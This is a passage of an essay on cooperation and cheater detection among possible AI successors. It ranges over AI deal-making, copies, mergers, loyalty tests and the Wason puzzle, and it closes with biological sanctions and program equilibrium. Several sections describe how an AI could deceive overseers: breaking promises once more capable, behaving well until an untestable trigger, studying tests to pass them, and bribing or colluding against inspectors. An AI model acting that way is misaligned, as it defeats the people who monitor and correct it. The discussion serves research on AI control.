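Yudkowsky and Soares reach a similar conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It*. They think a past promise can affect what a superintelligence does later, provided its partners could tell promise-keepers from promise-breakers when they made the deal. But such a commitment could be much narrower than honour, covering a single deal with a single partner. They compare such an AI to a car salesman who is honest with mechanics, because they can tell whether a car works, but sells broken cars to everyone else.

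They put humans in the second group of customers. Suppose an AI company has built a promising AI, and a reckless rival is two months away from building another that would destroy both humanity and the first AI. Humanity and the first AI would both gain from a deal in which people let the AI become a superintelligence and it agreed to treat them well. But people could not tell a real commitment from a lie or an honest mistake. Any test the AI offered might be mistaken or rigged. The AI might even make the promise sincerely and abandon it after becoming far more capable, much as few adults feel bound by promises they made at age four.

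Carlsmith is somewhat more hopeful because he thinks safety depends mainly on AIs refusing to take certain actions. An AI could reject deception without first considering whether it would lead to a better future, and its reasons might look very odd to a human. He compares this to image-recognition systems, which can be reliable enough for practical use even though they don't classify pictures quite as people do.

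An AI of this kind would not closely resemble either the calculator or the human friend, because it would refuse to cheat even when cheating would benefit it, but it might have no affection for anyone and no feeling like guilt. Carlsmith admits that such an AI might find a harmful plan that its scruples didn't rule out, and that strange motives make it harder for people to predict what an AI will do in a new situation. He thinks relying on such scruples in AIs smarter than humans is extremely dangerous but might work.

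### Whether useful cooperation would be worth anything

Suppose a population of machines cooperated at least as well as humans do, but only because it was useful. The comment apparently by Byrnes says such cooperation would have no value in itself. The author wants real friendship to exist in the distant future, and he counts a relationship as friendship only if the friends care about it for its own sake. The habit-follower in the earlier example is slower to leave than the calculator, but by this standard neither is a real friend.

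Another comment on Millidge's talk compares societies of machines to corporations. A corporation's identity, reputation and ability to enter into agreements are useful because they let people coordinate, but the commenter doesn't care about corporations for their own sake and thinks "a world of corps only would be a dead one". He can imagine an economy of machines with its own versions of trust, affection and play, but sees no good reason to be confident that it would include humans, or even machines with the kind of experience needed to appreciate any of it.

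The first comment is about motive, and the second is largely about experience. A machine might put real weight on its partner's welfare, as the friend in the example does, and still have no inner life, while one with a rich inner life might cooperate only for its own gain. Showing that competition produced unselfish machines would therefore answer the first comment but not fully answer the second.

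The contrast with human friendship may also be less sharp than it seems. Ruby (2024), in *Friendship is transactional, unconditional friendship is insurance*, argues that friends are making an exchange too. An insurer may have to keep paying a customer who can no longer pay premiums. A machine bound by a similar agreement would go on helping its partner after the accident, just as the friend does, so help that brings no return doesn't prove that the helper cares. Richard Kennaway replied that friendship differs from buying a loaf of bread because friends still have what they give each other.

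Ruby's view would undermine the first comment only if it were true of people's motives. Friendship may well have evolved because it was useful, but that doesn't mean people help their friends in order to get something back. Parents' love for their children also helps spread their genes, but few parents have that in mind. If machines came to care about one another because caring had been useful in training, their caring could be just as real.

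Yudkowsky and Soares are among those who would regret the loss of human feelings. They expect, for example, that a sense of humour would not survive if AIs with very different goals gained complete power, and they think this would be tragic even though the AIs would manage well without humour. But they don't think an AI must be conscious to deserve fair treatment. They guess that ChatGPT is not sentient and that future AIs won't be either unless researchers deliberately try to make them so. Yet they object to people promising ChatGPT money for better answers with no intention of paying, because they think people should deal honestly with anything they can make a deal with.

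## The view that the problems themselves may disappear

Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Millidge about how machines would come to keep their agreements, but all three discuss agents whose partners might cheat. A successor might have no such partners. Hume's farmers fail to cooperate because there are two of them and each cares only about his own corn. They would have no problem if a landlord ran both farms, if each cared as much about the other's harvest as about his own, or if they handed both farms to a manager who worked for them jointly. Writers on AI have proposed a machine version of each of these three solutions.

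### One agency with no rivals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of a singleton in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). A singleton's ruling agency can stop any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively controls matters such as taxes and the division of territory. A world democracy, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine could qualify. A world government would not count if independent space colonies were close enough to challenge it.

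Bostrom thinks life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually. He points to the growth of human organisation from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international bodies. Reliable lie detection and better surveillance could continue this trend, but wider use of cryptography could make central control harder.

But an agency with no rivals could still have subjects who cheat each other. Bostrom's singleton can contain many independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. Its top agency could make Hume's thousand neighbours drain their meadow, but two citizens haggling over a used car would still have to worry about being cheated whenever the agency wasn't watching.

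Some singletons would depend on catching cheats. Bostrom, for example, describes a moral code that tells its followers to favour other followers. Once enough agents follow it, the rest gain by joining, and the code could spread to everyone. This works only if followers can tell who is keeping the code, because otherwise an agent could accept the favours and ignore the rules. A singleton would be free of cheating only if all its parts wanted the same thing.

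### Copies that want the same thing

The biologist W. D. Hamilton found that natural selection favours helping a relative when r times b exceeds c, where r measures how closely the two are related. If b = 3 and c = 1, selection favours helping a full sibling (r = 1/2, so rb = 1.5) but not a cousin (r = 1/8, so rb = 0.375). Machines have no genes, but the rule also works if r is the weight that one agent gives another's payoff. The friend in the earlier example had r = 1/2.

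Suppose an AI wants there to be as many titanium cubes as possible, no matter who makes them, and it copies itself. Each copy values a cube made by the other as much as one of its own, so r = 1. If one copy can give up the metal for one cube to let the other make three more, it will. It has no reason to accept help without returning it, since that would mean fewer cubes.

Suppose a person who wants to be happy could be copied. Both copies would describe their wish in the same words, but each would want happiness for itself, so r could be as low as zero. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a study of whether AI could make institutions last for millions of years, warns that copies of a human brain could come into conflict for this reason. Identical twins can also fight over an inheritance, even though a biologist would give them r = 1 because they share their genes.

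Carl Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that even a fairly selfish person might want her copies to care about one another. The copies are emulations, software models of human brains accurate enough to replace people in almost any job. Suppose A makes two copies of herself, B and C, and cares equally about both. If B could give up 1 unit of benefit so that C gained 3, A would see a net gain of 2, but B would refuse if it cared only about itself. A therefore gets more of what she wants if she shapes B and C to value each other's welfare as much as their own (r = 1).

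Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Such a group could save an emulation at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterward. He estimates that this might multiply output several times. Members might accept deletion because they regarded another copy's survival as their own, or because they were devoted to a cause, as some soldiers are. If emulations multiplied until their wages barely covered the cost of their hardware, even a modest advantage would let a superorganism outbid everyone else.

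Cheating could vanish inside these groups but become more dangerous between them. Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first will destroy the other but lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Inhabitants who cared about their own survival would find this appalling, but a superorganism could treat these deaths as ordinary turnover because it could soon replace the lost members with new copies.

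Shulman's remedy is joint inspection. Each side would contribute copies to a monitoring team, which would run inside an open-source program that protected it from tampering. Any member could alert the world to a violation. The team would send only short, public messages and regularly return to a saved state, so that neither side could use it to steal secrets. Shulman thinks this could eventually join many superorganisms into a singleton, though they would have to start by checking one another for cheating.

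Wei Dai (2019) argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that the costs of coordinating human employees grow faster than a company does, which limits its size. One reason is that ten employees form 45 pairs who might misunderstand or work against each other, while a hundred form 4,950. AIs that shared a goal would avoid some of these costs. Dai extends the argument to countries, suggesting that those organised this way might outcompete any that were unwilling to do the same.

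Hanson is unconvinced, and replies in *Shulman On Superorgs* that evolution and human organisations have both achieved shared values mostly on small scales. A brain is more unified than a family, and a firm is more unified than a nation. He also thinks that property rights, contracts and trade could supply most of the gains Shulman describes at lower cost. For example, an emulation could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from other people's copies, and extending those rights to copies of the same person would cost little more.

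Hanson grants that copies trained for the same work would find it somewhat easier to agree, but he sees no reason for such groups to grow until they covered the world. If he is right, a successor society made of copies would still have many separate interests and would need some way to enforce its contracts.

### Merging two goals into one

Two companies that want to work together can either trade or merge. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) applied this choice to AIs. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce their contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems but adds others, since people inside the merged company may not do what its owners want. Dai suggested that merging might suit AIs much better, because they could create a third AI to pursue both their goals. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability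 to coordinate at low cost* describes this as combining their utility functions, which are rules that score each outcome by how much an agent wants it.

The simplest way to combine two utility functions is to multiply each by a weight and add the results. Millidge credits this idea to a paper by the AI researcher Andrew Critch and compares the weights to shares in a company. In an example from a reader's comment on Millidge's talk, an AI that wants paperclips has 99% of the bargaining power and an AI that wants staples has 1%. They merge into an agent that cares 99% about paperclips and 1% about staples, which can leave both better off.

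Whether they do depends on what they would get otherwise and on what "cares 1%" means. Suppose there are 100 tonnes of metal, and a tonne makes one crate of either product. A war would destroy 10 tonnes and leave the winner the other 90. The staple AI has a 1% chance of winning.

| | Crates of paperclips, on average | Crates of staples, on average |
|---|---|---|
| War | 89.1 | 0.9 |
| Merged agent splits the metal 99 to 1 | 99 | 1 |
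| Merged agent scores 0.99 per crate of paperclips and 0.01 per crate of staples | 100 | 0 |

Any split of the metal that gives staples between 0.9 and 10.9 tonnes, such as 99 to 1, is better for both AIs than war. But an agent that adds up weighted crates will never make a staple. Every tonne scores 99 times as much when made into paperclips as when made into staples, so the staple AI would do better to fight.

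The same weights can work if each extra tonne of a product matters less than the last, for example if the product's value grows with the logarithm of the amount made. An extra tonne then adds the product's weight divided by the amount already made. At 99 tonnes of paperclips and 1 tonne of staples, that is 0.99/99 = 0.01 for paperclips and 0.01/1 = 0.01 for staples, so the merged agent has no reason to move metal from one to the other. The AIs could also draw lots, with a 1% chance that the merged agent would make only staples. That would give the staple AI one tonne on average, which is still better for it than war.

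All of these gains come from the metal that the war would have destroyed. If the two AIs could already coexist without fighting or keeping guards, a merger that only split the metal 99 to 1 would save nothing, and the work of building a new agent would leave at least one of them worse off.

The merger is itself a deal, and either side could cheat on it. The staple AI has a reason to exaggerate its strength while they negotiate the weights. Each has to check that the new agent has the agreed goal, and each might hold back some metal. They could reduce the risk by building the new agent where both could watch and transferring the metal in small lots, each stopping if the other did. Once the new agent had most of the metal, it could force them to hand over the rest. They would need to detect cheating during the merger, but perhaps not afterwards.

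Some AIs might be unable to merge. If one AI must let its human operators shut it down and another has no such rule, the merged agent cannot fully keep the first AI's commitment while leaving the second AI as free as before.

People already do something similar on a small scale. According to another comment on Millidge's talk, friends and relatives partly adopt one another's goals, and firms and other institutions roughly combine their members' preferences. In terms of Hamilton's rule, these people have an r between zero and one, so both generosity and cheating are possible.

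AI mergers might also be temporary. Millidge compares such mergers to slime moulds, whose cells come together to reproduce and then separate. Minds that expected to separate again would each have a reason to keep something back for later, so the problem of cooperation would return before the merger ended.

### Defences against one's own parts

Millidge thinks ancient empires stopped growing largely because their rulers had to rely on other people. A pharaoh who sends a general to conquer new land has to worry that the general will try to take the throne. Tax collectors may keep the taxes. An AI could send a copy of itself instead and stay in constant contact with it.

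But the copy may change, and part of a large mind may start reproducing for its own benefit, much as a cancer cell does in a body. Millidge calls this danger "mind cancer". He therefore expects large minds to need defences against their own parts, even if every part began with the same goal.

*AGI and Lock-in* starts with the simplest kind of change, damage to stored information. A system can keep several copies of its goals and restore any damaged copy to match the majority. Suppose a single bit of the goals has a 1% chance of flipping before the next check. With three independent copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two have flipped, which happens about three times in 10,000. With five copies, the majority is wrong about once in 100,000. More efficient codes achieve similar reliability with less storage, and storing copies in many distant places protects the goals from earthquakes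 and other local disasters.

This does not protect against changes that come from learning. An AI has to learn about the world to be useful, and its goals may be mixed in with everything else it knows, as human values seem to be. If so, learning could change its goals even if the computer carries out every instruction correctly.

One answer is to reset AIs often to a thoroughly tested state. This discards what they have learned, and Hanson doubts that anyone could merge the knowledge of differently trained copies into a single mind. A single version that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. *AGI and Lock-in* agrees that constant resets would make AIs incompetent. For work that requires long experience, it suggests having less experienced copies supervise the experienced ones and approve each new design or idea. For important decisions, an institution could start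 many fresh copies, explain the situation to each in a different way, and have them compare their conclusions.

Voting works well only when the voters make different mistakes. If every copy finds the same bad argument convincing, ten thousand votes are no more reliable than one. Explaining the arguments in different ways might expose some of the bad ones, and less informed copies might notice that the others had abandoned a rule they never wanted to break. An institution that still feared changing its mind could refuse to consider certain ideas, or even stop philosophy and technological progress. This would make it more stable, but it would have to give up much of what a civilisation might want to do.

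The loyalty tests that *AGI and Lock-in* proposes are much closer to cheater detection than repairing a damaged file is, since a file has no goals and doesn't hide its damage. Testers would put an AI in simulated crises where it could harm the institution, and try to keep it from knowing whether each crisis was real. They would also examine its internal computations for signs that it was trying to find out. A disloyal AI could behave well until it saw a signal that the testers couldn't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. The proposed defence is to supervise the AI whenever it receives such an input.

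This is cheater detection in the full sense, because the testers are trying to tell a cheat from a cooperator before it acts, and the cheat may be trying to fool them. But it lacks much of what accompanies cheater detection in humans. A supervisor that can replace a disloyal copy with a tested one does not need anger or punishment, and a freshly reset copy does not need to build a good reputation, because its supervisors already know how it behaves.

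The supervisors can go wrong too, sometimes by absorbing the same information that corrupted the AI they were testing. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that if even a few of them stayed loyal and became suspicious, they could raise the alarm and have everyone involved reset. It concludes that, more likely than not, an institution could eliminate almost all internal drift if it wanted to, though it notes that its arguments don't rule out every possible cause. These claims are about what is feasible for an institution willing to spend heavily on stability, and they don't show that a typical successor would do so.

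Distance makes all this harder. A mind that filled a Dyson sphere, a structure built around a star to collect its energy, would be several light-minutes across, and Millidge estimates that it might have only one thought every few minutes. A question and its answer would take more than eight years to travel between the Sun and Alpha Centauri, and Pressman expects that kind of delay to split a single mind. Even if a distant part kept the same goal, it would know different things from the centre and so might act differently.

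Millidge thinks an AI that expected a distant colony to drift would not send one, which would limit how far a unified mind could spread. *AGI and Lock-in* is more optimistic, and suggests that if each expedition left with stable goals, separated civilisations might develop different habits but could settle their differences by a procedure fixed before they parted. This would require each to trust that the other still had the original goals after perhaps millions of years out of contact.

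### What better tests could do to human displays

Humans often judge one another without anything like a loyalty test. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom considered what might happen to the displays that people use instead, such as humour, dancing and art. These take time and energy, and one explanation for them is that they are hard to do well without a healthy body or a capable mind, so they help people attract partners and allies, much as a peacock's tail attracts mates. If machines could certify their quality more reliably and with less effort, these displays might lose their advantage.

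Competition could quickly eliminate wasteful displays. Suppose one kind of machine uses 20% of its resources on displays, while another uses 1% on an inspection whose results everyone trusts. If both use the rest to copy themselves, the second kind has 99 units for copying for every 80 available to the first. If the two kinds start out equally common, the second will be more than eight times as common after ten rounds of copying.

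In this example, machines still face the social problem of finding out whether a possible partner is any good, but they solve it more efficiently and no longer use the human method. Shulman also cites Bostrom's essay for the warning that unrestrained competition among emulations could largely eliminate happiness, conscious experience and humour.

Bostrom sees a singleton as one way to prevent such outcomes, because it could deliberately change which traits help an agent spread. For example, it could give extra resources to agents that danced or told jokes. Dancing and joking would then survive because the singleton rewarded them, even if nobody needed them to judge a partner.

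## How humans and other organisms control cheats

If people evolved a mechanism specifically for spotting cheats, and other species evolved something similar, that would be a reason to expect one in any successor that also has to deal with cheats. Psychologists have argued since the 1980s about whether people have such a mechanism, relying mostly on evidence from a four-card puzzle.

### The four-card puzzle

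In the 1960s, Peter Wason devised the puzzle now known as the Wason selection task. In a typical version, each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the four visible sides show E, M, 7 and 4. The participant has to say which cards to turn over to find out whether these four follow the rule that if a card has an E on one side, it has a 7 on the other.

The answer is E and 4. Only an E paired with a number other than 7 would break the rule, and either of those cards could be such a pair. The 7 is irrelevant because the rule allows other letters to have a 7 too. Most people choose the E alone or the E and the 7, and usually only about one in ten gets it right.

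People do much better if the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 20. The cards then stand for a beer drinker, a cola drinker, a 25-year-old and a 16-year-old, and most people see that they should check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink. In *The logic of social exchange*, Cosmides (1989) calls a rule like this a social contract, because it lets people take a benefit only if they give something up or meet a requirement. All 16 earlier experiments with ordinary social contracts had found a large improvement, while 14 of the 19 with other everyday rules, such as rules about food or transport, had found none.

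The usual explanation was that people have come across under-age drinkers, so they can easily think of someone breaking the rule. Cosmides tested this with unfamiliar rules, such as one requiring any man who ate cassava root to have a facial tattoo. In one story, cassava root was a rationed privilege that required the tattoo. In another, the rule only described a pattern. Men with tattoos lived in a different place from men without them, and perhaps everyone ate what was available locally. A second experiment replaced the law with a private deal, in which a man called Big Kiku promised cassava root to anyone who got a tattoo.

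Each experiment had 24 Harvard students, and each student solved four problems. These are the percentages who chose the logically correct cards:

| | Law | Private deal |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar social contract | 75 | 71 |
| Unfamiliar description | 21 | 25 |
| Familiar rule about transport | 46 | 38 |
| Abstract rule | 25 | 29 |

Familiarity can't explain why a strange social contract was easier than a familiar rule about transport. But social contracts might help people think logically, so Cosmides ran two more experiments, again with 24 students each, in which looking for cheats and thinking logically gave different answers. She reversed the rule to "If a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root." The logical answer is now to check the man with a tattoo and the man who isn't eating cassava, but neither can be a cheat, because the first has met the requirement and the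 second hasn't taken the benefit. The possible cheats are the man eating cassava and the man without a tattoo, and 67% of students chose those two cards when the rule was a law and 75% when it was a private deal. Only one of the 48 students gave the logical answer.

The timing of the exchange also mattered. In Cosmides's main experiments on private deals, the potential cheat received his benefit before he had to give anything in return. She had forgotten to include this delay in some of her pilot studies, and people then turned over only the card showing that he had received the benefit, not the one showing that he had given nothing in return. Several told her they had imagined the two parties meeting face to face, where either could see that the other had brought nothing and refuse to hand over the goods. Hume's farmers can't protect themselves this way, because their harvests ripen on different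 days.

Cosmides concluded that people have mental procedures specialised for social exchange, including one for detecting cheats. She argued that exchange could not have evolved unless people could detect cheats, since anyone who kept giving to them would have lost out to those who didn't.

### A patient who missed cheats

If the mind has a separate procedure for social exchange, an injury might damage it and leave other reasoning intact. *Selective impairment of reasoning about social exchange* (Stone, Cosmides and colleagues, 2002) describes a man, R.M., who seems to have had such an injury. A bicycle accident at 25 had damaged the front of his brain just above the eyes (the orbitofrontal cortex) and cut off both amygdalae, structures involved in emotion, from their main source of input.

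They gave him problems about social contracts and about precautions such as "If you work with toxic chemicals, then you have to wear a safety mask." Both are rules about what people must do, and they have the same logical form. The two kinds of problem were also almost the same length, averaging about 154 words. For comparison, 37 people without brain damage and two other patients with extensive damage in areas overlapping his answered each problem.

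| | Social contracts, % correct | Precautions, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| R.M. | 38.9 | 70.0 |
| People without brain damage | 69.8 | 71.0 |
| Patient R.B. | 83 | 85 |
| Patient B.G. | 100 | 100 |

R.M. did about as well as people without brain damage at spotting those who took risks without protection, but much worse at spotting cheats. The size of his injury doesn't explain this, because R.B. had lost more brain tissue. The difficulty of the problems doesn't explain it either, because the ones R.M. got wrong weren't the ones other people found hardest. His family said that he didn't realise when someone was taking advantage of him.

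This evidence still comes from only one man, R.M., who judged 18 social contracts and 23 precautions. Stone and colleagues say the case would be much stronger if someone found a patient with the opposite problem, who could spot cheats but not missing safety masks. R.M. also had trouble working out what other people were thinking and feeling. Understanding a story about a deal may require more of that skill than understanding one about toxic chemicals, so the accident may have damaged a broader social ability than detecting cheats.

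### Is the puzzle about cheats at all?

In *Relevance theory explains the selection task*, Sperber et al. (1995) argue that people solve these puzzles by interpreting the rule as they would any remark, rather than by reasoning about the cards. They ask what the rule's point is and choose the cards that bear on it. For example, if someone suggests buying cheap champagne and a friend replies, "If it's real champagne, it's expensive," the friend is denying that cheap champagne exists. Anyone who took the puzzle's rule as a similar denial would look for counterexamples, and so would choose the right cards without formal logic.

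Social contracts encourage this reading because their point is to forbid something, such as drinking beer under age. But other rules should work just as well if they make the counterexample easy to think of and important to know about. Sperber and two colleagues tested this with rules that had nothing to do with cheating.

In one experiment, participants were given a story in which the prince of an imaginary country claims that it has no serious economic problems. In one version, he says that everyone of working age has a job, which denies that there is any unemployment. In the other, he says that everyone over 65 is without a job, which denies nothing that anyone had suspected. The story and the cards were otherwise the same, and each version had 20 participants. With the first claim, 70% chose the correct cards, compared with 25% with the second.

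Another experiment used only letters and numbers, and a machine that was supposed to print an E on the back of every card with a 6. In one version, someone had just repaired the machine after it had been making mistakes, so a 6 without an E would mean it was still broken. The instructions also made such a card easy to picture by saying that the only other possible letter was A. Of the 21 people who had both kinds of help, 57% chose correctly, compared with 38% of people with either kind alone and 5% of those with neither.

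So a high score alone is not evidence of a cheat detector. Cosmides and two collaborators replied in 2000 that a well-designed mind would use the most specialised tool that fits a problem, and that a tool for social exchange is more specialised than one for understanding remarks in general. They also reported that people could find the possible cheats in a story about swapping potatoes for corn even when nobody stated an "if–then" rule and the two sides only said what they wanted.

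Sperber and Girotto (2002) answered in *Use or misuse of the selection task* that the specialised tool can't come first, because people have to understand a story before they can tell that it is about an exchange. They also pointed out that the potato problem tells people to look for cheats. Big Kiku's problem asks whether he got away with cheating anyone, as well as whether he broke his word. If people know that cheats take a benefit without giving what they owe for it, they only have to pick the cards that match either half of that description. This could explain why so many people gave the "cheat" answer when Cosmides reversed Big Kiku's rule.

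They tested how hard this is with 100 Italian students. One group looked through cards for internet orders on which the buyer might have been cheated, by paying for an item and not receiving it. Another looked for orders in a made-up category, food that wasn't Italian. In the first group 68% chose the right cards, and in the second 91% did. When told what to look for, the students were no better at finding cheats than at finding foreign food.

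In a second experiment, Sperber and Girotto repeated the potato problem but asked some participants to look for people who had made an exchange. Only 10% of these participants in one version, and none in the other, chose the cards that could reveal a cheat. This suggests that thinking about an exchange doesn't automatically make people look for cheats. But Sperber and Girotto also failed to reproduce one of the original results. When the deal had an explicit "if–then" rule, only 33% of participants found the possible cheats, compared with 66% in the earlier study, and they had no confident explanation for the difference.

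Changing what seems relevant can also make people's answers worse. In *Inept reasoners or pragmatic virtuosos* (2001), Girotto, Kemmelmeier and colleagues tested participants on rules about what people must do, which most participants usually get right. According to Sperber and Girotto, such a change made more than 80% of the answers wrong.

Later work has extended the finding to new groups without settling what causes it. A companion to the study of R.M. found that isolated hunter-horticulturalists who could not read also did well on social contract problems. *Can followers detect political leaders who cheat*, accepted for publication in 2024, reports eight Wason experiments in China. Participants couldn't identify political leaders' ideologies but judged leaders by whether they followed fair procedures. The researchers attribute this to cheater detection. Since these experiments use the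 same task, they are open to the same objection.

R.M.'s results are harder to explain by relevance, because the rules about safety masks also forbid something and the other participants found them as easy as the rules about deals. Sperber and Girotto reject studies of brain-damaged patients that rely on this task, but they don't explain why R.M. would misjudge relevance mainly when the rule is about a deal. They also say that Cosmides's hypothesis may be true and that nobody has tested it properly.

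The dispute may matter less for a successor than it seems. If Sperber and Girotto are right, people can find cheats with the same abilities they use to understand any story, and a machine with good general abilities presumably could too. If Cosmides is right, people need a special mechanism for finding cheats, partly because they are so poor at checking rules in general. A computer can check an "if–then" rule correctly every time, so it doesn't have that weakness.

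But the machine would need a definition of cheating. A program that checked the reversed tattoo rule by logic alone would inspect the two men who couldn't have cheated and skip the two who might have. In Marr's terms, its procedure would work perfectly but carry out the wrong computation. The correction would be small, since the program would only need to look for people who took the benefit without meeting the requirement.

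### Penalties without human psychology

Cosmides thought that a species which exchanges only one thing could use much simpler rules than people need. Her example was the cleaner fish, which eats parasites off larger fish. The cleaner only has to recognise its client and eat the parasites, while the client has to recognise the cleaner and not eat it. People exchange tools, information, labour and much else, so they need a test for cheating that works for anything they regard as a gain or a loss. A successor would probably need an equally general test.

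Some organisms without brains also penalise cheats. Bacteria called rhizobia live in small swellings, called nodules, on the roots of soybeans. They turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them in return. Converting nitrogen takes energy that the bacteria could use to reproduce. Several strains often share a plant, so a strain that supplied no nitrogen could still benefit from the growth that the other strains supported.

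In *Host sanctions and the legume–rhizobium mutualism* (2003), Toby Kiers and colleagues tested how soybeans respond to bacteria that stop supplying nitrogen. They made a normally cooperative strain cheat by replacing the nitrogen in the air around the roots with argon, which left the bacteria with nothing to convert. They did this to whole plants, to half of a plant's root system, and to single nodules. In each case, the bacteria that supplied no nitrogen reproduced only about half as well as those that did. The plants also seemed to let less oxygen into the unproductive nodules, which may be how they limit the bacteria's reproduction.

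The plants responded to how much nitrogen arrived. They can't have been recognising a bad strain, because the bacteria all belonged to the same one. They also penalised bacteria that were unable to help just as they would penalise real cheats, whereas people care a great deal about the difference. The penalty is large enough that most cheats would reproduce less than cooperators. If bacteria that saved their energy could otherwise leave 40% more offspring than cooperators, halving that number would leave them with 1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7 times as many. Cheating would spread only if it more than doubled the bacteria's reproduction before the penalty.

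A cleaner fish would often rather eat a client's protective mucus than the client's parasites, and the client can't see in advance which it will eat. In *Image scoring and cooperation in a cleaner fish mutualism* (2006), Redouan Bshary and Alexandra Grutter showed that clients use more information than Cosmides's simple rule requires. Clients that could watch two cleaners spent more time near one that was cooperating with another fish than near one whose behaviour they couldn't judge.

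Bshary and Grutter then tested the cleaners, using plates of food in place of clients. The cleaners learned to eat more of the food they liked less when their behaviour at one plate affected whether they could feed from another. This simple form of reputation works without gossip, since each client sees the cleaner's behaviour for itself, but a cleaner has less reason to behave well when no other client is watching.

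### Cheats within a family or a body

Honeybees show that close relatives can need policing too. Workers normally leave reproduction to the queen, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker's relatedness to her own son is 1/2, but her relatedness to the queen's son, her brother, is only 1/4. By Hamilton's rule, she can therefore gain by laying her own eggs.

Her interest in other workers' eggs depends on how many males the queen has mated with. If there was only one, all the workers are full sisters. Each is related to a sister's son by 3/8, which is more than 1/4, so she would have no genetic reason to stop her sisters from laying. But honeybee queens mate with many males. With ten equally successful fathers, only about one worker in ten is a full sister, and the rest are half-sisters, whose sons are related to her by 1/8. Her average relatedness to another worker's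 son is then

0.1 × 3/8 + 0.9 × 1/8 = 0.15.

That is less than 1/4, so each worker gains if the colony raises the queen's sons instead of other workers' sons. With two fathers, she would gain equally from either. In *Worker policing in the honeybee* (1989), Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher tested whether workers act on this interest. They gave colonies male eggs laid by queens and by workers, and found that workers removed the worker-laid eggs much faster. Destroying an egg takes away what the worker who laid it would have gained, so the bees don't have to identify or punish her.

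The cells of a body are even more closely related, since nearly all of them descend from one fertilised egg and begin with the same genes. But mutations can produce cells that multiply at the expense of the rest, which is the source of Millidge's comparison with parts of a large artificial mind. *Cancer across the tree of life*, a 2015 review by Athena Aktipis and colleagues, treats cancer as cheating of this kind. It lists five ways that cells normally cooperate: they limit their own division, die when they should, split up the work, share resources, and look after their common surroundings. Cancer cells fail to cooperate in some or all of these ways. The review found cancer or similar growths in many kinds of multicellular life, including animals, plants, fungi and algae.

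Animal bodies have several defences against cheating cells. Cells check their own DNA, and badly damaged cells may stop dividing or destroy themselves. If this fails, immune cells can recognise and kill some abnormal cells. Plants have no roaming immune cells, but their cells have rigid walls and mostly stay where they are, so an abnormal growth is much less likely to spread. The walls limit the harm a cheat can do even if nothing has detected it.

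| | How a cheat is identified | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| People | Someone has taken a benefit without paying the cost | Anger, punishment or refusal to deal again |
| Soybeans | A nodule supplies too little nitrogen | Less oxygen, and about half the reproduction |
| Clients of cleaner fish | They watch the cleaner with another client | They spend their time near a more cooperative cleaner |
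| Honeybee workers | An egg differs from those the queen lays | They remove the egg |
| Animal bodies | Damaged DNA, or signs of abnormality on a cell | The cell stops dividing, destroys itself or is killed by immune cells |

### From beans to minds that plan

In all these cases, something makes cheating less beneficial to the cheat than it would otherwise be. Soybeans and mammals are too distantly related to have inherited their methods from a common ancestor. This supports Millidge's view that cooperation under competition tends to come with defences against cheats. The honeybees and cancer cells also suggest that shared origins would not be enough to prevent cheating among copies of a machine, at least if the copies could change.

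But biologists mostly study partnerships that have lasted, and others may have collapsed because they couldn't control cheats. These cases are therefore better evidence that lasting cooperation often needs some control than that every group that needs control will develop it. They also can't show how often cooperation survives without control, because biologists chose them for their controls.

The methods have little in common. Soybeans don't need to remember individual bacteria, and honeybees don't need to know which worker laid an egg. Each method seems to depend on the evidence available and the power one side has over the other. Soybeans can measure nitrogen and restrict oxygen, so they don't need a client fish's ability to watch and compare. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's view that different minds could do the same work in different ways. It also suggests that Millidge's condition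 of roughly equal power is not always necessary. A soybean has far more control over its bacteria than they have over it, yet it still feeds them because it needs their nitrogen.

A cheat that can plan would be harder to control. Bacteria can't work out how a soybean measures nitrogen and then supply just enough to pass. Cancer cells do get past the immune system, but through mutation and selection. Most abnormal cells die, and the few that happen to escape detection multiply. A planning machine could study a test in advance and pass it on the first attempt. Cleaner fish come a little closer to planning, since they can learn within their own lifetimes when good behaviour brings them more food.

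Planning could also make control easier. The soybean's penalty leaves cheating bacteria with fewer descendants, so it can take many generations to change how the bacteria behave. An agent that foresaw the penalty might never cheat, and two agents that could plan might agree on rules and inspections before they had anything to lose. But planning could also make control harder, because agents might bribe the inspector or join forces against it.

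The experiments on people have a similar gap. They test whether participants can pick out a possible cheat when the cards are accurate and the story explains what counts as cheating, but none of the people on the cards is trying to deceive the participant.

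## Detecting cheats by inspecting the other machine

People have to rely on clues such as a blush or a neighbour's warning to judge whether someone will cheat, but machines might be able to inspect each other directly. If Hume's farmers were computer programs, each could read the other's code before the harvest and find out whether the other would help.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, imagines two programmers who each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Each would most like to use the other's space and keep their own private, so they face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each submits a program that makes the choice, and a computer runs both. Tennenholtz uses John von Neumann's old idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

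Suppose both programmers submit the rule "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise, defect." The programs match, so both cooperate, and each programmer gets 2 in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. If one programmer submits a different program instead, the other program defects, and the one who switched gets at most 0. Neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. This cooperation doesn't require repeated meetings, reputation or a sense of honour.

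Tennenholtz proved that programs like this can sustain any outcome in which each player gets at least as much as it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. Inspection can therefore enforce some very unequal deals. For example, one program could always help while the other helped half the time, for average payoffs of 0.5 and 2.5. The first player would still do better by accepting this than by changing its program and getting 0.

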